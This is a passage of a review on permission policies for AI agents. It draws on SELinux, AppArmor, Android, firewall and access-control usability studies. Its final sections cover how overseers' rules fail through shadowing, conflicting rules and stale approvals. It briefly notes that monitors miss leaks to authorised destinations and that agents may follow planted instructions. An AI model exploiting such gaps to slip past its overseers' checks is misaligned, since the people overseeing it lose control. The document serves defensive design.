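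*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for data leaks. Its capabilities restrict an agent's purpose, operations and destinations, the kinds of data it may handle, and how far it can delegate. They prevent an agent from sending data to unauthorised outside destinations. But if an authorised destination is visible to outsiders, no monitor can prevent leaks to it without examining the content or quantity of what the agent sends, because it can't otherwise distinguish a stolen password from a harmless message.

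For this reason, *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system for running agents with capabilities, adds a separate check on where information flows.

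## What happened when operating systems adopted detailed access policies?

With capabilities, whoever starts a program decides what it can reach. Linux distributions have for more than twenty years used a different approach, mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets central rules that programs and ordinary users can't override. The two main systems are SELinux, originally developed by the US National Security Agency, and AppArmor. Both can limit a program to the files and network connections it needs, so their history shows how people cope with large numbers of detailed rules.

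Ordinary Linux permissions depend on who runs a program. The Fedora Project's *What is SELinux?* explains that SELinux adds stricter controls because a faulty or malicious program can otherwise do anything with the files its user controls. If that user is root, the administrator's account, those can include every file on the system.

### One paper, protected two ways

Suppose the text editor Emacs should be able to read and change one paper. In SELinux, each running program has a label called a domain, and each file has a label called a type. This is a simplified version of a rule in *Mandatory Access Control with SELinux*, a 2006 magazine article:

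> `allow emacs_t paper_t:file { read write };`

An SELinux rule can let any program in the domain `emacs_t` read and write any file of the type `paper_t`. SELinux denies any operation that no rule allows, so a real policy also has to list smaller operations, such as opening the file.

This single restriction takes several rules because Emacs must also start in the right domain. According to *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2009), the domain that launches Emacs needs permission to run the program file and to switch to `emacs_t`, and `emacs_t` must accept that file as an entry point.

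AppArmor has no labels. It keeps a profile for each confined program, listing the paths the program may use:

> `/usr/bin/emacs { /home/anna/paper.txt rw, }`

The letters `rw` stand for read and write. A working profile would be longer because Emacs also needs access to its own settings and libraries. A profile restricts a program to the actions listed, and programs without profiles are unconfined.

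The two approaches give different results when somebody reorganises the files:

| Event | SELinux | AppArmor |
|---|---|---|
| The paper moves to another folder on the same disk | It keeps its label, so the rule still applies | Emacs loses access unless the profile covers the new path |
| A different file moves to the paper's old path | It keeps its own label, so Emacs can't open it | Emacs can open it |
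| Somebody gives the paper a second name (a hard link) | Both names lead to the same label | Each name has its own permissions |

AppArmor restricts which links a confined program can create, so the program can't easily use links to widen its own access. An unconfined program could still create those links.

Labels cause a different problem. If a user moves a web page from a home folder to the web server's folder, the page keeps its old label and the server can't read it. SELinux stores labels with the files, and a separate list of path patterns determines which label each file should have (Edge, 2004, *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*). A repair command can reset the labels from that list. SELinux therefore still depends on paths, but only when it assigns or resets labels.

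Someone who limits an agent to a shared folder has the same choice between a rule on the folder and a label on each document. The rule covers anything a colleague later moves into the folder. A label stays with its document when the document moves, but someone has to assign it correctly first.

### From strict to targeted

The developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, first tried to confine the whole system by adding the NSA's strict SELinux policy to Fedora Core 2 in 2004. According to the Fedora Project, this exposed hundreds of problems in the policy and showed that no single strict policy could suit all of Fedora's users. Any installation that differed from the default would have needed a local expert. One of the developers recalls in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, a post on a Red Hat mailing list, that SELinux clashed with systems that users had customised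 in unexpected ways.

The developers replaced it with a "targeted" policy, which confines the services most exposed to attack and puts most other programs in a domain called `unconfined_t`. SELinux still checks programs in that domain but allows them to do almost anything. The targeted policy is therefore fine-grained for the confined services and very coarse for nearly everything else.

At first the targeted policy covered nine network services. Edge looked at the rules for one of the simpler ones, `ntpd`, which keeps the computer's clock accurate. The rules had to specify its network port, the kinds of connection it could open, the file where it records the clock's drift, its access to random numbers, and its right to change its own priority, among other things. Edge wrote that this much detail for each service made it easy to see why critics found SELinux too complicated.

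Coverage then grew, and a later Fedora list has about 80 entries, many of them ordinary system programs. Red Hat was more cautious with its commercial version. Its *Targeted Policy Overview* for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 lists 12 confined services, while `sshd`, which accepts remote logins, ran unconfined. Red Hat supported only the targeted policy and didn't ship the strict one.

Fedora kept the strict policy as an option, but it was broken in Fedora Core 5. Smalley (2006), an NSA developer, confirmed this in a reply to a user (*ANN: Fedora Core 5 SELinux FAQ*) and blamed the way the developers had split the policy into many small modules, not its strictness.

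Switching from the strict policy to the targeted one was also much easier than switching the other way. Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* advised readers to test the strict policy on a spare machine first, because it would probably block things they wanted to do, but said that moving back to the targeted policy should cause no major trouble. Like the developer with a narrow GitHub token, administrators would notice every missing permission but hardly any unnecessary ones.

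### What the shipped policies protected

Chen and colleagues compared how much protection several of these policies gave. They collected the rules, file permissions and running services from installed servers, then computed every minimal set of programs an attacker would have to compromise to carry out a given attack. They used the policies as shipped because very few people change them.

In one of the attacks, a remote attacker installs a rootkit, software that gives lasting control of a machine from inside its operating system. With neither SELinux nor AppArmor on, an attacker could do this on Ubuntu 8.04, a Linux distribution released in 2008, through any of seven services by compromising just one program. Turning on SELinux protected only one of the seven.

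| Server and policy | Routes through one program | Routes that need two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux (targeted policy) | 1 | 13 |

SELinux gave both the worst and the best result in the table, so the quality of the policy mattered more than the choice of system. The comparison between Fedora and Ubuntu is rough, because it treats all programs as equally easy to compromise and each server had some attack routes that the other lacked. Both releases are also old, and Chen and colleagues calculated the routes without carrying out any attacks.

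Some of Ubuntu's services had no SELinux restrictions, and others had their own domain but too many permissions in it. For example, the program that obtains the computer's network address could load code into the kernel under SELinux, but not under AppArmor. Both systems had rules for `sshd`, but an attacker who took it over could still load kernel code under either one. Someone who only counted the confined programs would have missed these gaps.

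Neither system gave much protection against a malicious program that a remote attacker leaves on the disk for a user to run later. No rule mentioned the new program, so it would run unconfined. A tool newly connected to an agent presents the same problem if the policy allows everything it doesn't list.

### Checking 50,000 statements

Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003), in *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, examined whether a detailed policy met a simple goal. The NSA's example policy, on which Fedora based its early policies, had more than 50,000 statements. These made over 100,000 permission assignments to about 700 subject types (kinds of running program) and groups of types.

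The goal was to prevent any program outside a small trusted core from altering anything the core relies on. Jaeger and colleagues wrote a tool called Gokyo that found each conflict with this goal and the policy lines responsible. The whole policy contained too many conflicts to consider together, but each was independent of the others, so the team could work through them in small groups.

Gokyo suggested a solution for each conflict, but a person had to decide. For example, the startup scripts read settings that the program for adding users can change. Jaeger and colleagues decided to trust that program and add it to the core. In other cases they removed the less trusted program, withdrew a permission, or required the trusted program to check what it read.

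The resulting core had 30 subject types, half of them for administrative jobs that people rarely do. Five cases remained in which a trusted program would have to check its input. Jaeger and colleagues thought most of these were solvable but hadn't verified it. They also assumed that the machine would run a web server, so a machine with another purpose could need a different core.

They considered a simpler kind of policy, which would have been easier to check, but they expected it to make programs so inconvenient to use that people would eventually get around it. They therefore kept the detailed policy and checked it against a short general goal.

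### Rules written from a log

Few administrators write SELinux rules from scratch. They can instead run SELinux in permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them. A tool called `audit2allow` then generates rules from the log that allow the recorded actions. The administrator is supposed to review these rules, load them and switch to enforcing mode, which blocks violations.

Permissive mode is useful because the program keeps running, so one trial can reveal many missing permissions. In enforcing mode, the program may stop at the first refusal, and the administrator has to fix that problem before finding the next one.

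But a record of refused actions shows only what a program tried to do. If a game tries to read `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds scrambled passwords, `audit2allow` can produce a rule like this:

> `allow game_t shadow_t:file read;`

If an administrator accepts the rule, the policy will allow the attempted theft. Permissive mode also doesn't prevent any harm the program does during the trial.

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested how well people could confine applications. They recruited 46 people, mainly from IT students, a Linux user group and a security association, and analysed the results of the 39 who finished. Each person tried to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game using three systems in random order. The game was a simulated Trojan horse that also tried to reach passwords, private files and system settings.

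With SELinux, participants used a graphical tool to create an outline policy, then command-line tools to fill it in from the program's recorded actions. With AppArmor, they ran the program and then allowed or denied each action it had attempted. The researchers had developed the third system, FBAC-LSM, but didn't tell the participants this. Its users chose a purpose for the program, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and filled in details such as the download folder. The system had ready-made rules for each purpose, so it didn't need to derive them from the program's behaviour.

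| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced a policy on Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Enforced a policy, and Opera still ran | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Average number of threats left open | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |

The SELinux results would look even worse if they included the seven virtual machines that froze and didn't start, apparently because the participants' own rules blocked something the machines needed. The threat counts cover only the later participants, because 22 earlier ones couldn't create their own policies for the game. SELinux already had one, which gave no protection against the threats in the test.

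Ten of the 38 AppArmor users wrote a profile for Opera but never enforced it, probably without realising they had left it in the equivalent of permissive mode.

AppArmor users also approved much of what the Trojan horse tried to do. Schreuders and colleagues report that 74% of those who enforced a profile on the game let it read the password file, and 68% gave it unrestricted network access. These percentages fit a total of 38 people better than the 27 who enforced a profile, so they may include people who left the game unconfined. If so, about 63% of the enforced profiles gave access to the password file. Those who noticed nothing suspicious included security professionals and Linux administrators. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could.

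The password file was readable only because the researchers had deliberately misconfigured the machines to see whether a second layer of protection would help. SELinux is also arguably meant for experts, but many ordinary Linux users have no other system of this kind installed.

A mistake in FBAC-LSM's ready-made rules affects everyone who uses them, though one correction also fixes it for everyone. For example, the shared "Web Browser" rules mistakenly gave access to another browser's settings. This was one reason the FBAC-LSM policies left more threats open among the 23 people who enforced a policy on Opera with both systems, an average of 7.8 compared with 4.7 for AppArmor. However, only 57% of those AppArmor profiles let Opera work, compared with 96% of the FBAC-LSM policies.

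### Android's central policy

Android adopted SELinux in 2013, and its policies now protect billions of devices. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) traces the policy's development through 16,100 recorded changes.

Android's developers started with a loose policy, much like the one Fedora had ended up with. An early change, "make all domains unconfined", removed most of the restrictions so that the policy wouldn't block anything people needed. The developers then tightened one domain after another and had removed the unconfined domain by Android 6.0, released in 2015. It took them years to reach something like the strict policy that Fedora had abandoned.

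Android had important advantages because Google maintains the base policy and the phones that use it run largely the same system services. Phone owners don't normally install new services or edit the policy. Downloaded apps vary much more, and SELinux treats them coarsely, putting most of them in a few shared domains. A separate permission system controls whether an app can use the camera or read contacts.

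Google also uses `neverallow` rules to limit what other rules can permit. For example:

> `neverallow game_t shadow_t:file read;`

This rule takes effect when developers build the policy. If any other rule would let the game read the password file, the build fails. Someone who pastes in `audit2allow` output that would grant this access therefore gets an error. The rule has no effect on a running phone, where SELinux already denies any access that no rule allows. Such rules protect only against dangers that someone thought to prohibit.

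The policy has grown large despite central maintenance. Counting its rules understates its size, because one rule can cover whole groups of programs and files. Im and colleagues instead counted the elementary permissions in each rule, which they call "boxes". A rule that lets 10 programs read 20 types of file would count as 200 boxes. They found that the policy's complexity grew exponentially by this measure, and they expect that people will eventually need new tools to understand it.

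Some of that growth improved security. In 2015, researchers disclosed that attackers could use a crafted video to exploit serious flaws in Stagefright, Android's media software. Google later divided the media service into several smaller ones with separate permissions. The split required more domains and rules, but an attacker who took over one of the smaller services gained fewer permissions. One therefore can't tell from a growing number of rules alone whether a policy is getting worse.

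### What device makers added

Google's policy doesn't cover the extra hardware and services that each manufacturer adds. From Android 5.0, every process had to run in a confined domain, so manufacturers had to write their own rules for these additions. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) examined the policies on several Android 5.0 devices and found recurring problems.

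Reshetova and colleagues found that manufacturers often left files and devices under general default types instead of defining new ones. A rule that gives a program access to one such file also gives it access to everything else of that type, so a policy might have a separate rule for every program and still be coarse about resources. They also found rules that seemed to serve no purpose.

Manufacturers keep many of their policy additions private, so these are missing from the public record that Im and colleagues studied. The full policy on a phone can therefore be more complicated than Google's part of it. Google's compatibility tests check finished devices against its `neverallow` rules, which gives Google some control over rules it didn't write.

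### SELinux and AppArmor today

SELinux and AppArmor are both still widely used. Ubuntu and Debian turn on AppArmor by default, while Fedora and Red Hat use SELinux with a targeted policy that now covers far more services than it did in 2004. Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS* describes how SELinux is used on Google's laptops.

In February 2025, the openSUSE project made SELinux the default for new installations of Tumbleweed, its continuously updated Linux distribution. Existing installations kept AppArmor, and new users could still choose it. When Novell owned SUSE, it had promoted AppArmor as the easier alternative to SELinux. Most users depend on the policy that comes with their distribution, so the change doesn't show that SELinux rules have become easy to write.

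Policies also remain hard to check by hand. HEP Journals' notice *An approach for SELinux policy analysis via semantic execution* (2026) presents a new analysis method as necessary because real policies often run to thousands of statements.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

Detailed operating-system policies worked best where an expert team could write rules once and many machines could use them for years. The rules for `ntpd` are an example, because every copy of the program does the same job. A rule for an agent's task, such as fixing one failing build, may be useful for only an afternoon, so the work of writing and checking it is much harder to justify unless software does most of it.

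Some parts of an agent's environment do stay the same. An MCP server is an ordinary program, and one that only queries a single database needs much the same files and network addresses every day. An administrator could confine it with an AppArmor profile or an SELinux domain. This would limit its use of the system functions that Li, Li and colleagues found in nearly half of the servers they scanned. But it wouldn't limit what the server does at the provider with a broad token, because those actions happen on the provider's computers.

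Operating-system rules also can't easily distinguish jobs that run inside one process. In 2004, a reader of Edge's article complained that when one web server ran several customers' PHP programs, SELinux treated them all as the web server. An agent that handles email and code in one process would likewise have the same permissions for both, unless separate software tracked its current task.

Learning rules from past behaviour is riskier for agents than for ordinary programs. Schreuders and colleagues found that rules learned this way gave good protection when the program behaved well during the trial. But an agent that has behaved well can later follow planted instructions, so a week's record of refused calls may include attempted attacks. Permissive mode is also more dangerous for an agent that can send email or make payments. A simulation could record those calls without carrying them out,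 but the agent's later steps might then depend on results it never received.

The success of FBAC-LSM suggests that it is better to start by defining permissions for common jobs in advance. An organisation could keep one set for sorting bug reports and another for preparing invoices, and correct each in one place. The evidence is a single study by the system's own designers, with two familiar programs. Agents often get jobs that no existing set fits, so somebody would still have to handle those exceptions.

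`neverallow` rules probably transfer best to agents, because nobody has to predict the task to write them. "No agent may change its own permissions" applies whether the agent is fixing a build or handling an invoice. But these rules need updating when the tools change. After GitHub merged its issue tools, a ban on the old tool for creating issues would no longer have matched anything. Android's build fails if a rule names an undefined type. Software that checks an agent's policy could similarly refuse to load a rule that names a tool the provider no longer offers.

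## How often are large rule sets wrong?

Most Linux users run an SELinux or AppArmor policy that came with their distribution. Firewalls are better evidence of what happens when organisations write their own detailed rules, because every company has a different network to describe. A firewall controls which traffic may pass between networks, and each rule specifies a source, a destination and a service, such as email or file sharing.

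Companies keep these rules secret, since they would show an attacker where the gaps are. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, had access to some because he had developed software for auditing them.

### Two samples of firewalls

Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) examined 37 rule sets from Check Point firewalls, dating from 2000 and 2001. The smallest had 5 rules and the largest had 2,671. A plain count of rules understates the difficulty, because one Check Point rule can list many sources and destinations, and it applies to traffic between every pair of the firewall's network connections, or interfaces. Wool therefore measured a rule set's complexity as

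> RC = rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2

Objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to, *i* is the number of interfaces, and the last term is the number of pairs of interfaces. A firewall with 144 rules, 968 objects and 4 interfaces, roughly the average in the sample, scores 144 + 968 + 6 = 1,118.

A misconfiguration is a rule set that allows or refuses something its author did not intend it to. Wool didn't know what each company had intended, so he counted violations of standard security guidance instead. He looked for 12 types of violation, such as letting any service in from outside, and counted each type at most once per firewall, however many rules caused it.

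Nine of the 12 types of error appeared in more than half the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls let any service in, and about as many accepted insecure logins to the firewall itself. The number of error types rose with the complexity of the rule set (RC), roughly as ln(RC) + 1.5, which gives about 6 types at a complexity of 100 and 8 at 1,000. Every firewall with three or fewer types had a complexity below 100, but two firewalls in that range had at least six.

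The link held in a second sample. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, of which 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. The two makes organise their rules differently, so he needed a new measure:

> Check Point: FC = rules × interfaces + objects
>
> Cisco PIX: FC = lines in the configuration file − 50

Subtracting 50 allows for the standard lines in every PIX file. Wool also drew up a new list of 36 error types that applied to both makes. A firewall of complexity FC had roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 of these error types, or 6 at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed some source to reach any destination with any service.

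Neither sample was random. The organisations had paid for an audit or auditing software, possibly because they already suspected a problem, and Wool had co-founded the company that sold the software. The error counts may therefore overstate how many errors firewalls have in general. But Wool counted only violations that an outsider could recognise, so he will have missed rules that broke a company's own policy.

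### Does a longer rule set cause the errors?

These studies don't show that splitting a coarse rule into finer ones causes mistakes, though people often cite them first when arguing against detailed rules.

The first difficulty is that Wool's count would rise with the size of a rule set even if people wrote every rule with equal care. If every rule has a 1% chance of containing a particular type of error, a set of 10 rules has about a 10% chance of containing that type somewhere, and a set of 100 rules has a 63% chance.

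Complexity is also hard to separate from the size and history of the network. In the average 2004 firewall, objects made up nearly nine-tenths of the complexity score, so the score mostly reflects how many things the company had named. Wool found that firewalls running on Sun computers tended to have more errors, and suggested that they had longer histories and more administrators. Either factor could make a rule set both longer and more prone to errors.

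A long rule set isn't necessarily fine-grained. Many of the errors Wool counted were very coarse rules, such as "allow any service". An administrator who replaced that rule with ten rules, one for each necessary service, would add nine to the complexity score and remove a serious error. Neither study compared a coarse and a fine-grained policy for the same network, which is the comparison an agent's overseer would need.

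Wool advises companies to put a new part of the network behind its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. His 2010 formula predicts about 14 types of error for one firewall with a complexity of 1,000, and about 6 for each of ten firewalls with a complexity of 100, or 60 in all. Many of the 60 would be repeats, and each would expose a smaller part of the network, so the advice may still be good. It is similarly unclear whether replacing one agent that has a long policy with ten that have short ones would help.

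### Settings that nobody changes

Bad default settings may also cause many errors, and changes to Check Point's firewall allow a rough test of this. Versions before 4.1 came with three very broad rules switched on. Version 4.1 switched them off and added a set-up wizard that created two further protections. Firewalls on the older versions had an average of 9.63 of the 12 error types, compared with 7.17 for those on 4.1 or later.

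The new default settings could have removed five types of error but removed only about half that many, probably because upgraded firewalls kept their old rules. Only 8 of the 37 firewalls ran the older versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In the 2010 sample, newer versions made no difference. By then Wool was counting only errors in rules that administrators had written, which better defaults can't correct.

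Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied defaults on a larger scale. They obtained the settings of all the many thousands of customers using one version of a commercial storage system. Most of the 412 settings controlled things other than permissions, such as time limits and buffer sizes. More than half of the settings (223) had each been changed by fewer than 1% of customers, and 96 had been changed by nobody. Only 25 had been changed by a majority of customers.

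Developers keep adding such settings because each one seems harmless. Xu and colleagues quote a discussion in which the developers of Hadoop, a system for processing data on many machines, weren't sure which value to choose, so they made it configurable. A search of the mailing lists found nobody who had used the setting. Across the four products in the study, developers added settings almost seven times as fast as they removed them.

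Xu and colleagues estimate that the storage company could hide or remove 51.9% of its settings while affecting fewer than 1% of customers. In their study of reported problems, however, 94 of the storage system's 207 errors arose because a customer had wrongly left a setting at its default. The same kind of error caused Hadoop users to lose data when their machines restarted, because the default location for data was a temporary folder. Very few of these errors involved settings that customers rarely change, so removing those settings wouldn't have fixed the faulty values. At best, a shorter list might have helped people notice the settings that mattered. Xu and colleagues believe it would, but they say their data can't show that fewer settings lead to fewer errors.

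Permissions also differ from buffer sizes because removing a narrow permission that only 1% of customers use forces those customers to take a broader one. They would be like the GitHub app that needs to read private code and has to accept write access as well.

### What administrators do after a refusal

Rule sets also change after installation, often because a legitimate user is denied access. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) covered 486 real cases, according to Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2026) in *From Paranoia to Compliance*. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) report in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that the administrator's solution granted too much access in 38.1% of cases.

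The cases came from sources such as online forums and mailing lists. An administrator who quickly found the right fix had no reason to post, so 38.1% is probably higher than the rate for all such fixes. According to the study, many of the mistakes came from trial and error, partly because the software didn't report why it had denied access.

Shen and colleagues describe a typical case. A user couldn't download a video from a Vsftpd file server, and the log contained little more than "Permission denied". The server had blocked the download because a pattern in its `deny_file` setting happened to match the video's name. The administrator didn't know this and tried several other changes, some of which opened the server to more people.

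They then examined five widely used server programs and found that between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where a program could refuse access produced no log message under normal settings. Most of the messages that did exist left out something an administrator would need. For example, the PostgreSQL database has 12 kinds of privilege, but its message may name only the table to which access was denied. An administrator who can't tell which privilege is missing may well grant several, or all 12. Fine-grained permissions are therefore useful here only if the refusal message identifies the missing permission.

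To test this, Shen and colleagues wrote a tool that adds the missing details to log messages, and gave 32 administrators six real access problems to solve. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also helped them find the cause in 64.2% less time on average. This is stronger evidence than the firewall correlations because only the messages changed. However, the test was small, and the tool's own designers ran it and chose the problems.

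A person overseeing an agent faces the same choice when a call fails. If the error message names the missing permission, they can add just that one. If it doesn't, the quickest way to get the agent working again is to grant a broad scope that is sure to include it.

Busch and colleagues read 316 questions about securing systems, posted on Stack Exchange sites between 2017 and 2023, and found access control among the most difficult subjects. They selected only posts with "harden" or "hardening" in the title or tags, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often rule sets are wrong.

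### Permissions that nobody thought to give

The studies so far mostly concern policies that allow too much. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, measured errors in policies that allow too little. They used records from an office building where 29 people opened 25 doors with their phones, and anyone with authority over a door could delegate that authority to someone else.

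In 10,911 attempts to open a door, people had to correct the policy on the spot 212 times, or about once in every 51 attempts. The rate was low, but 39 of the corrections delayed someone by more than ten minutes and 21 by more than an hour. The researchers also asked each person in charge of a door whom they would be willing to admit, so they could compare the policy in force with the intended one, which Wool couldn't do.

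Seven outer doors in the building had a single rule that admitted every user, and all the corrections were for other doors, which had more selective rules. The need for corrections is the clearest drawback of fine rules in any of these studies, though the coarse rule would have been unacceptable for a private office.

Bauer and colleagues tried to predict missing permissions from patterns in the access record. If most people who use a shared office also use the lab, a new student who has opened the office will probably need the lab too, and the software can ask the person in charge before the student is locked out. With suitable settings, the method predicted 58% of the intended permissions that nobody had used yet, and it would have prevented 43% of the delays.

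Some patterns were misleading. People who entered through one outer door might often visit the professor whose office was next to it, and the software would then suggest that the professor admit everyone who used that door. The researchers therefore dropped patterns that led to rejected suggestions. A person still had to approve each new permission, and a careless approver could have replaced a missing permission with an excessive one.

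The method can't find excessive permissions because it flags only access that people seem to lack. It also relies on people with similar jobs needing similar access, so it would suit a group of agents that all sort bug reports better than one assistant whose tasks change every day.

### When two rules disagree

An author can also get a policy wrong with only a few rules, if two of them conflict. Suppose a teaching assistant, Jana, belongs to one group that may edit a file and another that is forbidden to. In Windows, the refusal overrides the permission, even if someone adds a new rule that gives Jana access by name. To give her access, somebody has to remove her from the second group or change the rule for the whole group, and either could affect other people or other files.

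In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (2009), Reeder, Bauer and colleagues compared the Windows method with one in which the more specific rule wins, and a refusal wins only if neither rule is more specific. They divided 54 technical students who had never been system administrators into three equal groups. One group used the new method with a grid showing who could actually access each file, another used the same grid with the Windows method, and the third used the ordinary Windows screens. The simulated file server had about 500 users and groups and about 500 files and folders.

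| Task | Grid, specific rule wins | Grid, Windows method | Ordinary Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Jana access despite her group's ban | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Keep Charles's access when he joins a banned group | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Make a group's ban apply to Kent, who has his own permission | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Average of all six tasks | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

Each figure is the share of participants who set the policy correctly. Because the first two groups saw the same grid, the method for settling conflicts must account for most of the difference between them. That method raised average accuracy by 28.7 percentage points, while the grid alone raised it by 8.4. The conference version, *More than skin deep* (2011), reports significant differences in five of the six tasks.

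The averages depend on the choice of tasks. Reeder and colleagues chose two tasks that favoured each method by default and two, including Jana's, that favoured neither. They don't know how often each situation arises in practice. Experienced administrators might also have done better with the Windows method, since they would have seen it before.

Greater accuracy isn't always safer, either. A mistake in Jana's task keeps her out, which she will notice, but a mistake in Kent's task can leave him with access that the ban was supposed to remove. Reeder and colleagues accept this as a slight risk, which a good display of the resulting permissions would reduce.

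Agent policies also need a way to settle conflicts between rules. Progent applies "forbid" rules first, so an overseer can't make an exception to a ban just by adding a rule that allows it. This order is safer for a ban that should never have exceptions. But an overseer who expects a specific rule to override a general one will write policies that don't work as intended, even if they fit on one page.

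### Over-granting in the cloud

Parkinson and colleagues cite two much larger counts, one from cloud computing and one from services that build software automatically. In 2023, Microsoft reported that the accounts of people and programs across several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more authority than they needed. A workflow is a series of automated steps, such as testing a program each time somebody changes its code.

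The 1% figure depends on how finely a provider divides its permissions. If a program has one broad permission and uses part of it, it counts as using 100% of what it holds. If the provider then splits that permission into 50 and the program still holds them all but uses only one, its use falls to 2%, although it can do the same things as before. An unused permission may also be necessary. For example, an account for restoring backups might do nothing for a year and then be essential.

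The GitHub figure is easier to interpret. Separate mistakes in detailed rules across hundreds of thousands of workflows would have given some too much authority and left many others about right. A rate of 99.8% suggests that nearly everyone had accepted the same broad default, and so got no benefit from the finer permissions available.

Both counts are several years old, and neither concerns agents. The closest recent evidence is Ma and colleagues' study of database servers, where the excess permissions began in the set-up instructions, before any customer had written a rule.

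### From firewalls to agents

The best evidence in these studies is about feedback and how conflicts between rules are settled, because Shen and colleagues and Reeder and colleagues each changed one thing and measured the result. The evidence against broad defaults is weaker but still good, since it comes from firewalls, storage systems and GitHub workflows. Wool twice found a correlation between the size of a rule set and its errors, but there are several ways to explain it without supposing that fine rules cause errors. An overseer therefore has good reason to want narrow defaults and informative refusals whether the policy is coarse or fine.

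It is much harder to say how often policies for agents are wrong. Ma and colleagues measured what servers requested, which may differ from what a customer granted. The tests of Progent, ToolFence and models' choice of tools all used artificial tasks. None of these studies measured how often a working organisation's policy differs from what its author meant.

The study of office doors suggests a way to measure this, using the policy in force, a log of the calls the agent made and those the software refused, and a separate statement from the owner of what the agent should be able to do. The owner's statement would be the hardest to get, because the owner of a general assistant might give a different answer for every task, whereas the person in charge of a door could list the people they would admit.

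## How do complicated rules cause oversight to fail?

Wool's studies link larger rule sets to more errors, but they don't explain how a particular policy goes wrong. One cause is that a sensible rule can fail because of another rule. Suppose an agent can use a company's finance server, and its policy has two rules. Software reads them from the top and applies the first one that matches:

> 1. Allow every tool on the finance server.
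> 2. Refuse `send_money` when the amount is above 900.

The agent can send 5,000, because rule 1 matches the payment and the software never reaches rule 2. Someone who searches the policy for a payment limit will find one and may assume it works.

### Rules that cancel each other

Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, call this problem shadowing and treat it as a critical error. The firewalls they studied also apply the first matching rule. They defined five anomalies that can occur within one firewall, and each has an equivalent in an agent's policy:

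| Anomaly | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Allow every finance tool | Refuse payments above 900 | The limit never applies |
| Generalisation | Refuse payments above 900 | Allow every finance tool | The limit works as an exception |
| Correlation | Allow every tool on the customer database | Refuse deletion at every provider | The agent can delete customers, but couldn't if the rules were swapped |
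| Redundancy | Allow every finance tool | Allow `read_invoice` | The later rule changes nothing |
| Irrelevance | Any | Refuse a tool that no provider offers | The later rule never matches |

Generalisation and correlation are only warnings, since an author may intend them. Redundancy can cause trouble later. If somebody deletes the broad rule to cut the agent off from the finance server, the agent can still read invoices under the narrower rule.

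Progent applies refusals first, so the payment limit would work wherever it stood in the list.

Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules from a description of what a network needed, in two exercises. The first took about 40 rules on a single firewall, and the second took about 90 rules across three firewalls. Experts' anomalies equaled about 8% of the number of rules in the first exercise and 18% in the second. The figures were 13% and 26% for intermediate administrators, and 27% and 39% for beginners. Many of these anomalies were redundant rules, which don't let the wrong traffic through.

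Here the error rate per rule also rose with size, whereas Wool's error counts could have risen even if every rule was equally likely to be wrong. One likely reason is that most anomalies involve a pair of rules, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules, from 780 pairs with 40 rules to 4,005 with 90. But the second exercise also allowed conflicts between firewalls, which may explain some of the increase, and 12 people is a small sample.

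### Whose rule wins?

The rules for an agent often come from several people. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, examines the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and decide which ones need approval. Such a program may combine rules from the user, the organisation, the project's files and other tools' settings. Suppose an agent tries to renew a web address, and three rules apply:

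- In March, the user clicked "always allow" for `renew_domain`.
- In June, a colleague added a project file that allows every tool at the company that registers web addresses.
- In September, the employer banned every tool that spends money.

The outcome depends on how the software settles conflicts:

| Method | Renewal |
|---|---|
| Any refusal wins | Refused |
| The newest rule wins | Refused |
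| The most specific rule wins | Allowed |
| The user's rules override the employer's | Allowed |

The employer's security team could test the September ban on a new account, see it work and never learn that it fails for users with old approvals. The cases Joshi says builders should test include an old "always allow" that overrides a newer ban and an add-on whose approval overrides a ban. Joshi recommends checking refusals before anything else and testing every combination of rules, modes and add-on answers to find any that override a refusal. Joshi's own program did not always check refusals first. The paper draws on that program and on informal tests of ten others, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

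*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that makes no decision unless the most specific matching rules agree.

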